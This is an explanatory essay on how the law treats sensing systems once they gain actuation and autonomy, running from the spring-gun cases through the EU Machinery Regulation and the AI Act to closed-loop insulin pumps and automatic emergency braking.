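# When adding actuation and autonomy to a sensing system should change its legal category

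## What is the difference between a system that senses and a system that acts?

A sensing system collects or interprets information about the world but changes only what people know. Cameras, microphones and smoke detectors are examples. Many such systems can now also act on what they detect, by locking a door, stopping a car or refusing a payment. Lawmakers then have to decide whether the old rules still fit. This problem is older than computers and arises even with a tripwire.

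A wire across a garden path can ring a bell in the owner's house when someone walks into it. The owner then looks out of the window, sees a thief or a lost child, and decides what to do. If the wire is tied to the trigger of a loaded gun instead, it still detects a pull, but the pull now fires the gun without anyone first looking and deciding what to do.

A spring gun is a firearm, often a shotgun, that the victim sets off by touching a wire, much as a victim sets off a landmine. The Court of Appeal recounted in *R v Cockburn* (2008) that in the hungry years after the Napoleonic Wars, English landowners set these guns against poachers and people looking for food.

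### The spring gun cases

English judges at first asked whether the trespasser had been warned. In Ilott v Wilkes (1820), a man gathering nuts in a wood stepped on a wire, and one of nine or ten hidden guns shot him. The court refused him damages because he had known the guns were there. It accepted that the owner could not lawfully have wounded him in person, but Justice Holroyd reasoned that a trespasser who knows about the guns and enters anyway fires the gun himself.

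*Bird v Holbrook* (1828) concerned a trespasser who had no warning. Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun there, with wires about fifteen inches above the ground, and put up no notice. Bird went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him severely above the knee. Quimbee's summary of the case for law students gives his age as nineteen.

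Bird won. *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (1926), by the American lawyers Bohlen and Burns, explains that the missing notice mattered most to Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in Ilott. An owner who hopes to deter people tells them about the gun, so Holbrook's silence suggested that he meant to hurt someone. Justice Burrough gave a broader reason that applies with or without a notice. He said that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly," and Holbrook could not lawfully have even detained Bird if he had been there.

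American judges took up the broader reason. In *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), the Supreme Court of Connecticut heard the case of a man who had warned his neighbour and then scattered poisoned meal for the neighbour's trespassing fowls. Justice Sherman used the case to criticise *Ilott*. He imagined an owner who announces that he will stand in his hundred-acre field with a loaded gun and shoot anyone who enters. The announcement gives the owner no right to shoot, and Sherman could not see how leaving a wire-triggered gun in his place would give him one. He also objected that a spring gun inflicts death "without the interposition of any intelligent being", so a malicious poacher and a confused wanderer run the same risk.

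By then *Ilott* had caused a public outcry, and Parliament had made setting such guns a crime in 1827. The offence survives as section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861*, which covers a spring gun, a man trap or any other "engine" that is likely to kill someone or cause very serious injury. The person who sets it must intend that it may kill or gravely injure a trespasser or anyone else who touches it. Someone who takes over land and knowingly leaves another person's trap in place commits the same offence. There are exceptions for ordinary vermin traps and for devices that protect a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise, but not for posting a warning sign. The offence is complete once the gun is in position, even if no one trips it.

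The 1857 case Wootton v Dawkins, which Bohlen and Burns describe in a footnote, comes very close to a direct comparison of the bell and the gun. A man walked into a wire and set off a loud explosion that threw him down and slightly injured his face and eyes. The court held that the 1827 Act did not help him, because it did not cover a device that was only likely to cause alarm, and he had no evidence that this one was likely to kill or gravely injure.

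The best-known American decision is the Iowa Supreme Court's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Bertha Briney had inherited a farmhouse that stood empty for years. Over a decade, intruders broke in, smashed windows and took household goods. She and her husband Edward boarded up the house and posted "no trespass" signs, then tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed at stomach height, but lowered the barrel towards the legs at his wife's suggestion. Five weeks later, Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his leg above the ankle.

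Katko pleaded guilty to larceny and paid a $50 fine. He also sued, and a local jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the judgment, although it declined to rule on whether punitive damages were proper, because the Brineys had not raised the point at trial. The court reasoned that the law values human safety above property. An owner may use reasonable force to protect possessions, but not force likely to kill or cause serious injury, unless the intruder also threatens somebody's life or safety. Owners gain no right to use more force by using a machine or, according to the authorities the court quoted, by posting a warning.

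Justice Larson dissented. The Brineys had testified that they wanted only to scare intruders, and he thought the jury should have had clear instructions to decide whether that was true. He would have let owners of buildings with valuable contents use devices meant to repel intruders without seriously injuring them. On his view, liability for the same gun and wire could depend on what the owner intended.

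### The power to harm and the missing person

When a tripwire is connected to a gun instead of a bell, the device can injure someone, and the owner no longer decides whether to fire. Courts have given these two changes different weight.

The decision in Katko v. Briney depended on the injury. Edward Briney would have had no right to shoot a man for stealing fruit jars even if he had been in the bedroom and fired the shotgun himself, so his absence did not make an otherwise lawful shooting unlawful.

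Bohlen and Burns give the fullest account of why an owner's absence can matter. An owner who is present can tell a visitor from an intruder, must usually give a warning before using force, and can fit the force to the threat. A wire does none of this, but neither do barbed wire and spiked railings, which courts let owners use. The injuries these cause are usually slight, most people can see them or know to expect them, and owners have few other ways of guarding a long boundary. Because owners may cause some small harms indirectly, with a fence, that they could not inflict by hand, Bohlen and Burns doubted that Burrough's maxim was a real principle of the common law.

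The absence of a person is decisive in cases where the owner, if present, would have been entitled to shoot. An owner who shoots a harmless visitor has a defence if the owner honestly and reasonably mistook the visitor for a dangerous burglar. In State v. Green (1921), a South Carolina court denied that defence to an owner who had set a spring gun, even if the visitor's behaviour would have misled a reasonable person who was there. The defence requires that the owner actually believed there was danger, and nobody holds that belief when a wire fires the gun. Bohlen and Burns approved of the decision because, however suspicious the circumstances, there is always a chance that a person at the scene would have realised the visitor was harmless.

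### Sense, decide, act

These cases fit a pattern that engineers use to describe almost any automatic machine. A sensor turns some feature of the world into a signal. A person, a fixed rule or a computer program compares the signal with a goal and picks a response. A motor, a valve or software carries out the response. The sensor then reads the changed world and the cycle repeats, which is why people call it a loop. For example, a thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the boiler on if it is too cold, and measures again.

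When a wire on a door rings a bell, the wire senses that the door has opened, and the owner decides what to do and does it. If the wire fires a gun instead, the owner has still made a decision, but he made it once, in advance, for everyone who would ever open the door.

Four terms make the pattern easier to discuss. *Actuation* is the power to change something outside the system by physical means, such as a motor, valve, lock or weapon. A *digital action* is a change made through software, such as moving money, altering a record, sending a message or running a command. *Autonomy* is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. A *closed loop* is an arrangement in which the sensor's reading sets the action directly, with no person in between. (Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly, for any system that corrects itself by feedback.)

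The boundaries between these terms are not sharp. A bell has a moving part, but it only informs people, so the bell and its wire remain a sensing system. The explosion in Wootton was also meant as an alarm, but it knocked a man over. A spring gun is a closed loop because no person decides on each shot, but it has very little autonomy because it has no alternatives to choose from.

Actuation and autonomy vary separately, as four modern systems show.

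| System | Power to act | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plain camera that records a street | None | None |
| A robot that an operator drives by remote control | Physical | Low: the operator chooses each movement |
| Credit-scoring software that turns down applicants with low scores | Digital only | High: nobody reviews each refusal |
| A drone that picks its own route and decides what to follow | Physical | High |

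The remotely driven robot can break someone's arm even though a person controls every movement. The credit software has no moving parts, but it can still cause a family to be denied a mortgage. A rule that covered only systems with motors would therefore exclude the software, and the robot would fall outside a rule limited to systems that operate without human control.

Commercial products increasingly combine sensing and acting. In *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, Meyerowitz (2019) described a security robot whose makers advertised autonomous patrolling, object detection and "autonomous response". In a demonstration video, two of the robots roll up to a man peering through windows, and a drone follows him when he runs. Meyerowitz asked whether an owner could use such machines to injure thieves. On the reasoning in Katko, an owner protecting only property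 could not, and better sensors would make no difference, since a human guard with perfect eyesight could not lawfully have shot Katko either. Sensors that reliably tell people apart would matter in a situation like State v. Green, where force might be lawful against one visitor but not another.

### A new category or an added duty

A system's legal category determines which duties, tests, permissions or bans apply to it. A threshold is a feature or ability that moves a system into a different category or gives it a new duty. Lawmakers who think acting deserves more caution than sensing can move a system that acts into another category, or keep it in the same category and add to its duties.

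The law has treated the spring gun both ways. In *State v. Moore* (1863), Justice Butler of Connecticut found it hard to see how just setting spring guns on one's own premises could be unlawful, though the owner might have to answer for any injury. The gun stayed in the same category as other property, and the law applied after the harm. The English common law of Ilott and Bird in effect added a duty, because an owner could set the gun but had to warn people to escape liability. The 1827 Act changed the category by making spring guns a forbidden class of device. Setting one with the necessary intent was a crime even if it never went off. Iowa made a similar change after Katko. Under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), a provision that dates from 1979, setting the device is itself an offence.

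People will argue about where a category's boundary lies. In R v Munks (1964), a man had rigged live electric wires at a French window to keep his wife out of the house. The court quashed his conviction under section 31 because "engine" meant a mechanical contrivance and his wires were only an electrical one. Nigel Cockburn tried to rely on that ruling in 2008. He had hung a heavy steel object with about 20 four-inch nails from the roof of his shed so that it swung down when anyone opened the door. It struck an army officer, who raised his arm just in time to protect his face. Cockburn's lawyer argued that this device was not an engine either, because only gravity moved it, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Electricity can kill just as nails can, so the word "engine" matches the danger only roughly. Iowa's wording matches it more closely because it covers any trap that is meant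 to be set off by a person and can cause serious injury.

An added duty can be much narrower than a new category. Suppose a manufacturer fits a motorised lock to a door camera. Lawmakers could keep the product in its current category and require only that people inside can always open the door by hand. Or they could treat a camera with a lock as a different kind of product, with its own tests before sale and its own list of responsible people. An added duty can still be the stricter choice, because one demanding duty can cost a manufacturer more than a category with light requirements. Lawmakers can choose either option without settling whether robots need their own branch of law, which scholars dispute.

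### What each body of law attaches to

No single modern rule governs the step from sensing to acting. Product safety law is concerned with the ways a product can hurt someone. Data protection law covers personal data and decisions about people, so it can apply to a camera that cannot act. Policing rules cover searches and the use of force. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, applies mainly according to what a system is used for and the consequences if it fails. Adding a motor to a camera may therefore change how product safety law treats it but not how data protection law does, while adding software that ranks the people in the picture may do the opposite.

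## What does product safety law require once a device can move by itself?

A wall-mounted security camera that streams video over Wi-Fi already falls under several EU product laws, although it only senses. The General Product Safety Regulation requires businesses to sell only safe consumer products, and it covers dangers that more specific laws leave out. The Radio Equipment Directive applies because the camera transmits by radio. It covers electrical safety and interference, and since August 2025 it has also required internet-connected devices to protect networks and personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to build the camera securely and fix security flaws after sale, with most duties starting on 11 December 2027. Standards with the technical detail have begun to appear, as the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience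 Act* reports.

Whether a device can act makes little difference under these laws. For cybersecurity, the Cyber Resilience Act puts security cameras, which observe visitors, and smart door locks, which can keep them out, in the same entry of its list of "important" products.

### Adding a motor

Under EU law, whether a device counts as machinery depends partly on whether it has moving parts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Its basic definition of machinery is an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application. The assembly must also have, or be intended to have, a drive system that does not rely directly on human or animal effort. A camera with no motor does not meet this definition, but it would if the manufacturer added a motorised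 mount that turns it to follow people.

Even so, the swivelling camera will probably stay outside the Regulation, which excludes video equipment, information technology equipment and household appliances for domestic use when they already fall under the Radio Equipment Directive or the EU's low-voltage rules. A Wi-Fi camera that pans and tilts seems to count as video equipment, so adding the motor would not change its legal category.

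Suppose the manufacturer puts the camera on a heavy wheeled base and sells it to warehouses as a patrol robot. The product would be hard to describe as just video equipment, and it can knock someone over. The robot is machinery whether a guard steers it with a joystick or it finds its own way, because the definition does not depend on who controls it. The manufacturer cannot avoid the rules by selling the robot without its software, because a machine that only needs its application software uploaded already counts. Machinery normally needs a motor, but a hand-cranked hoist counts without one, presumably because its load can fall on someone whatever powers it.

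### What the manufacturer must do

The robot's manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. It has to work out how people will use the robot, including predictable misuse, list the ways the robot could hurt someone, and estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must first design out or reduce these hazards, then protect people against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training. For a patrol robot, this might mean limiting its speed first, then fitting bumpers, and then adding a warning label.

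Annex III of the Regulation contains the detailed health and safety requirements. The robot must not start unexpectedly or tip over, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once a stop command has been given. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard. Where the risks call for it, the control system must withstand foreseeable attempts by outsiders to make the robot dangerous. The robot also needs a log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after sale. This log must remain available for five years after each upload.

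The manufacturer then compiles a technical file with drawings, test results and the risk assessment. If sensor data controls safety-related operations, the file must also describe, where appropriate, what the system can and cannot do, the data used, and how the developers tested it. Authorities can demand the source code of safety software if they need it to check compliance. Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, supplies instructions, and keeps the file for at least ten years. If the robot is later found not to comply, the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall it.

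For most machinery, the manufacturer itself assesses whether the product meets these requirements before sale, even if the product will move among people. Adding a motor puts the robot into a new legal category with a long list of duties, but usually does not trigger a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body.

### Learning machines and machines without a driver

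The duties described so far apply equally to a robot that someone steers and a robot that steers itself. The Machinery Regulation adds others for machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Suppose the patrol robot learns quicker routes as it travels around the warehouse. Before selling it, the manufacturer must consider the hazards this learning could foreseeably create, such as a new shortcut past a blind corner. The control system must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space, whatever it learns. It must also be possible to correct the robot at any time to keep it safe.

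If software performs the safety functions, the machine must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The records serve only to show that the machine complies when an authority makes a reasoned request. This provision does not give a worker injured by the robot access to them. Annex III also requires the machine, where relevant, to respond appropriately to the people who work alongside it and to communicate what it is going to do and why in a way that operators can understand.

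These duties apply only to machines that learn, so they don't cover every machine that works without a person. A factory gate that closes whenever something crosses a light beam is a closed loop, like the spring gun, but its behaviour never evolves, so only the ordinary machinery duties apply to it.

A harder case is a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) that the manufacturer trains once and freezes before sale. Its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer changes. The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that a frozen network has stopped evolving, and an authority could reply that it evolved during training. The interpretation matters because almost the same phrase determines which safety systems need an independent check.

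Separate rules cover autonomous mobile machinery, whether or not the machine learns. This is mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must either work inside an enclosed and protected zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or both. It must also not collide with anyone on its way to the charging station.

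Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time and can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off. It must also perform its own safety functions while following a command, so a mistaken start command should not cause it to hit someone.

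A remotely driven robot depends on its driver for safety, so the law requires it to stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive in time. The law allows an autonomous robot to move without a person approving each movement, as long as the robot can keep people safe by itself and, where relevant, a supervisor can stop it.

### Sensors that count as safety components

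The Machinery Regulation also covers some products that never move, such as certain safety components. A safety component is a physical or digital product that a company sells separately to perform a safety function, and it can consist entirely of software. Its failure would endanger people, although the machine could run without it. The Regulation's examples include devices that detect the presence of people and "software ensuring safety functions".

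A program might analyse camera images, detect a person too close to an industrial saw and signal the saw to stop. The saw's brake does the physical work, but the program is still a safety component, with its own technical file and declaration of conformity, because a person it fails to detect may lose a hand. The same program sold to a shop for counting customers would not be a safety component. The code and images could be identical, and only the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states for the system, would differ.

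An alarm may also qualify, because the definition does not require the component itself to stop the machine. It could cover a detector that warns a forklift driver about pedestrians, if the detector's purpose is to reduce the risk of hitting them.

A sensing component can face stricter checks than the machine it protects. Annex I lists the products that need special procedures before sale. The manufacturer must always involve an independent body for products in Part A, but can avoid this for products in Part B by following harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request.

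| Product | Who checks it before sale |
| --- | --- |
| Patrol robot that is not in Annex I | The manufacturer |
| Person detector with fixed behaviour (Part B) | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise an independent body |
| Person detector with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning (Part A) | An independent body |
| Robot with a built-in safety system of the same self-evolving kind (Part A) | An independent body for that system, and the manufacturer for the rest |

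The independent body can examine the design and a specimen, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or check each unit individually.

Self-evolving safety systems are listed in Part A, along with vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered fixing tools. A category belongs there if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. The Commission can move categories between the lists, so learning detectors might move to Part B once good standards exist and it is clear how to assess their risks.

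Whether a machine needs an independent check depends on what its learning software does. Suppose a robot learns its own routes but relies on a conventional laser scanner to stop it before it hits anyone. The robot may be highly autonomous, but its safety function does not learn, so the manufacturer can do the assessment itself. A simpler machine that always follows the same track would need an independent check of its safety system if a self-evolving network decided when to brake.

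### Weapons, vehicles and police machines

The Machinery Regulation does not apply to weapons, including firearms, so a modern spring gun with a camera in place of the tripwire would fall outside it. The Regulation also excludes motor vehicles that have their own EU approval rules, but not machines mounted on them, such as a crane on a lorry. Similar exclusions apply to ships, trains and aircraft, and to machines that researchers use temporarily in laboratories.

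Another exclusion covers machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". It depends on what the manufacturer designed the machine for, so two robots in the same police station can be treated differently. A standard warehouse patrol robot is still regulated as machinery when a police force buys it, but a robot built specially to break down doors during raids is excluded.

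As a result, the manufacturer of a robot that might accidentally bump into a warehouse worker has to assess that risk under the Regulation, while the manufacturer of a robot specially designed to use force for the police does not. The police robot may still have to meet safety requirements in national law or the purchase contract, but not those in Annex III.

For a different reason, the Regulation does not cover most harm caused by digital action. Credit-scoring software that refuses a mortgage is not machinery, because it has no drive system, and it is not a safety component, because it does not protect anyone from a machine. This is true even if the refusal seriously harms the applicant.

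### The move to Section B of the AI Act's list

A safety component that uses machine learning is also an AI system, so the AI Act may apply to it. The Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems, which may be sold only if they meet them. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Under a Section A law, the high-risk requirements apply directly. Under a Section B law, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the high-risk requirements have to be introduced through the product law.

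In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also narrowed the AI Act's own definition of a safety component. The move to Section B took effect on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French occupational-risk organisation.

The case for the move is that it spares manufacturers from following two sets of rules for one product. In EUROGIP's example, the manufacturer of a vision system that detects people near a machine might previously have had to assess the system under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. The omnibus cites the risk of overlap and the special nature of machinery, and says that one sectoral law will be simpler. A company that has built presses for decades also already knows the machinery rules and the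 bodies that check compliance.

The saving may be smaller than it sounds. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 already made its requirements part of the assessment under the Section A product law, so a manufacturer would not normally have needed a second certificate. According to another recital of the omnibus, companies can build AI checks into their existing risk and quality systems, and the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". An opponent of the move would make a similar argument.

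A second objection is that the requirements replacing those in the AI Act do not yet have final wording. The Commission must write them into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, and must provide a level of protection consistent with that Act. EUROGIP accepts that lawmakers meant to keep the duties and reorganise them, but warns that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

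Some duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, may also no longer apply. The AI Act requires employers, for example, to inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The omnibus does not require the delegated acts to reflect the article on deployers, and the Machinery Regulation is addressed mainly to manufacturers, importers and distributors. Member states could fill this gap with their own rules to protect workers who use machinery, but protection might then vary by country.

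On balance, the move makes sense if the delegated acts closely match the AI Act, because manufacturers would then have one rulebook and workers would lose little protection. If the Commission writes weaker requirements, the same software will be regulated less strictly in machinery than in other products.

### Dates, standards and guidance

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The rules for high-risk AI under the other product laws in the AI Act's Annex I also start on that second date, a year later than lawmakers first planned. Until the delegated acts apply, a self-evolving person detector will need an independent assessment against the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, including the limits on its task and the one-year records. Its manufacturer may not yet have to meet the additional AI requirements, such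 as those on training data.

Machines placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale, and old certificates remain valid until they expire. However, products with these certificates may need a supplementary certificate for the new AI or cybersecurity requirements, according to the draft minutes of an April meeting, the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Industry had asked in several papers for the cybersecurity requirements to be delayed to align them with the Cyber Resilience Act, but the Commission said at the meeting that it did not foresee a delay.

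Standards are a more pressing problem. A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal. In April, standards bodies and the Commission's consultants were checking about 670 existing machinery standards against the Regulation, and people at a meeting that month worried about gaps on AI and cybersecurity. The Commission planned to list standards with restrictions where they had gaps. It expected to publish the first batch between July and September, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report from CECE, the construction equipment industry's European association. On 14 September, the European standards body CEN was still presenting the review's status and next steps, according to the notice for its webinar *Harmonized standards in support of the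 Machinery Regulation* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), dated 4 September, added new standards for industrial robots and autonomous farm machinery to the list that supports the 2006 directive, but it also repeals that whole list on 20 January 2027. A robot manufacturer that follows the new standards will therefore keep the legal benefit after that date only if the Commission lists those standards again under the Regulation.

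Gaps in harmonised standards can also change how strictly the law treats a product. A manufacturer of conventional person detectors can assess them itself only if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement. If the standards leave out cybersecurity, for instance, the manufacturer has to pay for an independent check, even though the gap doesn't make the detector more dangerous.

The Commission's official guide to the Regulation would help clarify terms such as "self-evolving", but it was far from finished in spring 2026. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes a "wide variety of positions" on safety functions that use AI. The leader of the subgroup on this topic had written a basic draft for the experts to comment on, and they planned more meetings for June and July. Another subgroup had not started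 on autonomous mobile machinery because it was dealing with overhead power lines first. The guide will not be binding, so courts could read the Regulation differently.

EUROGIP described the delegated acts as still to come in August 2026. After the Commission adopts one, Parliament and the Council will each have two months to object, and either can extend that period by another two. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show they meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. But those standards are also late, which is one reason Parliament and the Council gave for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules.

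## How do medical and road safety rules treat the step from warning to acting?

Manufacturers of glucose monitors and cars sell some systems that only warn the user and others that use similar sensors but can also act. Researchers have measured what happens to the people who use each kind, so the legal categories can be compared with the actual harm.

### From a glucose reading to a dose of insulin

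People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they inject it or wear a pump that delivers it. Too much insulin can make someone pass out or have a seizure within hours, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

A continuous glucose monitor is a thin sensor under the skin that takes a reading every few minutes. The simplest form displays readings on a phone and sounds an alarm if glucose is too high or too low. This is a sensing system, and the wearer decides what to do. The next step is a pump that stops delivering insulin when the sensor detects low glucose. In the most advanced products, software also increases the dose when glucose rises. Most still need the wearer to enter meals, but between meals they are closed loops.

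A wrong glucose reading has different effects at each step. If the sensor only displays the reading, the wearer may notice that it doesn't match how they feel and check with a finger prick. A pump that can only suspend insulin may withhold it wrongly, and glucose then rises over several hours. A dosing system that acts on a falsely high reading may deliver insulin to someone who is asleep, and the insulin can't be removed once it has been delivered.

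### The EU's highest class

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can certify simple class I devices themselves. Devices in higher classes need a notified body, an independent organisation that checks them before sale. The manufacturer applies the 22 classification rules in Annex VIII, although authorities can challenge the result, and a device covered by several rules takes the highest class, according to *Guidance on Classification of Medical Devices* (2021) from the MDCG, the EU's coordination group of national device authorities.

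A glucose sensor that informs dosing decisions is generally in class IIb, because a bad reading can lead to serious harm. An insulin pump that follows the wearer's commands is also in class IIb, because it delivers a drug in a potentially hazardous way. Rule 22 puts a device in class III if it treats the patient and has a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. BSI's *MDR Classification Rules*, a summary from a notified body, marks Rule 22 as new in the 2017 regulation.

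The pump moves from class IIb to class III when its own measurements start to determine the treatment. The power to act doesn't cause the change, because a class IIb pump can already harm its wearer. A pump that only suspends insulin probably meets this test too, since withholding a drug is also a way of managing the patient, although a manufacturer might argue that a rare, brief suspension does not "significantly" determine the treatment.

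Rule 22 can apply even when a person is involved, as defibrillators show. With many public defibrillators, the machine analyses the heart rhythm and makes the medical decision that a shock is needed, and a bystander then presses the button to deliver it.

The notified body examines the technical documentation of every class III device, whereas for most class IIb devices it can assess representative samples. The manufacturer of a class III device must also normally run a clinical investigation, though some devices that build on products already on sale are exempt.

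The move to class III has less effect under the AI Act. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), said that medical AI is high-risk if the device needs a notified body, which in practice means roughly class IIa and above. Adding automatic dosing to a class IIb monitor that already uses AI to interpret readings would therefore raise its medical class without changing its category under the AI Act.

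The EU may soon reorganise these rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) aims to simplify the device regulations and would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Lölfing, the device rules would become the main rulebook for medical AI, much as the Machinery Regulation has for machinery. Eglovitch reported in June 2026 that this was still a proposal. The separate AI omnibus keeps medical devices under the AI Act but lets the Commission lift AI Act requirements that the device rules already cover.

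### Three device types in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has three classes, and class III is again the strictest. The FDA used to put automated insulin systems in class III. The MiniMed 530G, a pump that suspended insulin at a set glucose level, went through class III approval in 2013, and the MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed loop, did so in 2016. The agency reviewed each as a complete system, so a company that wanted to change the sensor or the pump had to submit the whole combination again.

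Between 2018 and 2019 the FDA created separate device types for the three parts of the loop and put all of them in class II. Each type has "special controls", requirements written for its particular hazards.

| Part | EU class | US class | Examples of US special controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor that can feed other devices | Generally IIb | II | Accuracy limits at low, normal and high glucose; secure and reliable data transmission |
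| Pump that accepts commands from other devices | IIb by itself | II | Accurate delivery; safe treatment if the connection fails; a record of critical events |
| Software that calculates and commands doses | III as part of a closed loop | II | Clinical evidence; defined requirements for compatible sensors and pumps; safe handling of missing data |

The controls account for what a connected device might do with the sensor's readings. In the clinical study that supports the sensor, no reading above 180 milligrams per decilitre may coincide with a true blood glucose value below 70. A person who saw such a reading might doubt it, but a controller could deliver insulin when glucose was already too low. The FDA therefore applies some of the requirements for safe dosing to a product that only senses.

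In the terms used earlier for spring guns, the EU moves the closed loop to a new category, while the United States keeps the loop's parts in one class and adds duties to each. The American approach makes it easier to replace one part and ties the duties closely to particular failures. Its weakness is that a fault may arise from how the parts work together even when each part meets its own requirements. The US rules partly address this by requiring the dosing software's manufacturer to define which sensors and pumps are suitable. The EU's class III examination considers the whole treatment function, but the same class applies to an insulin controller and to a closed loop that could do much less harm.

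In the United States, some software that only gives advice is not a medical device. Congress excluded software that supports health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but not software that analyses medical images or signals. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exclusion, saying it would generally not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Neither the exclusion nor the relaxed guidance covers an automated insulin controller, which acts on a sensor's signal without a professional reviewing each dose. Apps that advise patients rather than professionals are also outside the exclusion.

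### What happened when pumps began to act

In a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Bergenstal and colleagues randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes to a sensor and pump with or without automatic insulin suspension. Over three months, a combined measure of the depth and duration of low glucose at night was 37.5% lower in the group with suspension. Four people had severe episodes of low glucose, all in the control group. Long-term average glucose changed by about the same amount in both groups, so the interruptions did not noticeably worsen overall control.

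A larger change came with automatic dosing. In a six-month trial published in the same journal in 2019, Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 112 people to a closed-loop system and 56 to a sensor and a pump they controlled themselves. Participants were 14 to 71 years old. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. The closed-loop group also spent about 13 fewer minutes a day with low glucose.

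Neither group had an episode of severe low glucose. One person in the closed-loop group developed diabetic ketoacidosis after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed. The same failure could have happened in the control group, whose members also wore pumps, so the case provides little evidence about automatic dosing. With 168 participants, the trial was large enough to show that glucose control improved but too small to measure the risk of rare software faults.

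Such faults have appeared after sale. In 2024 Tandem, a pump manufacturer, recalled a version of its iPhone app that repeatedly crashed and restarted. The constant Bluetooth traffic this caused drained the pump's battery, which could make the pump shut down and stop delivering insulin. By mid-April that year, the company had reports of 224 injuries and no deaths. Unlike a monitor with a flat battery, a pump with a flat battery leaves its wearer without treatment as well as information. Another manufacturer, Insulet, had to correct an app in 2023 because it could drop a decimal point at the start of a manually entered dose, so that .5 units became 5.

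Sensing systems can also injure people. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors could give falsely low readings, which might lead wearers to eat too much sugar or skip insulin. By then it had reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with the fault. The wearers were free to decide what to do, but many had no reason to doubt the readings. A large legal gap between a sensor and a closed loop is harder to defend when people routinely follow the sensor's readings.

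### From collision warning to emergency braking

Forward collision warning uses a camera, radar or both to detect that a car is about to hit something, and alerts the driver with a sound or a light. Automatic emergency braking can use the same sensors but also applies the brakes. It intervenes briefly and otherwise leaves the driving to the driver, unlike systems that take over steering and speed for long stretches.

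*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014 for cars with and without these systems. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often. A low-speed system that braked without first warning the driver cut these crashes by 43%, and a warning combined with braking at higher speeds cut them by 50%. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20%, 45% and 56%.

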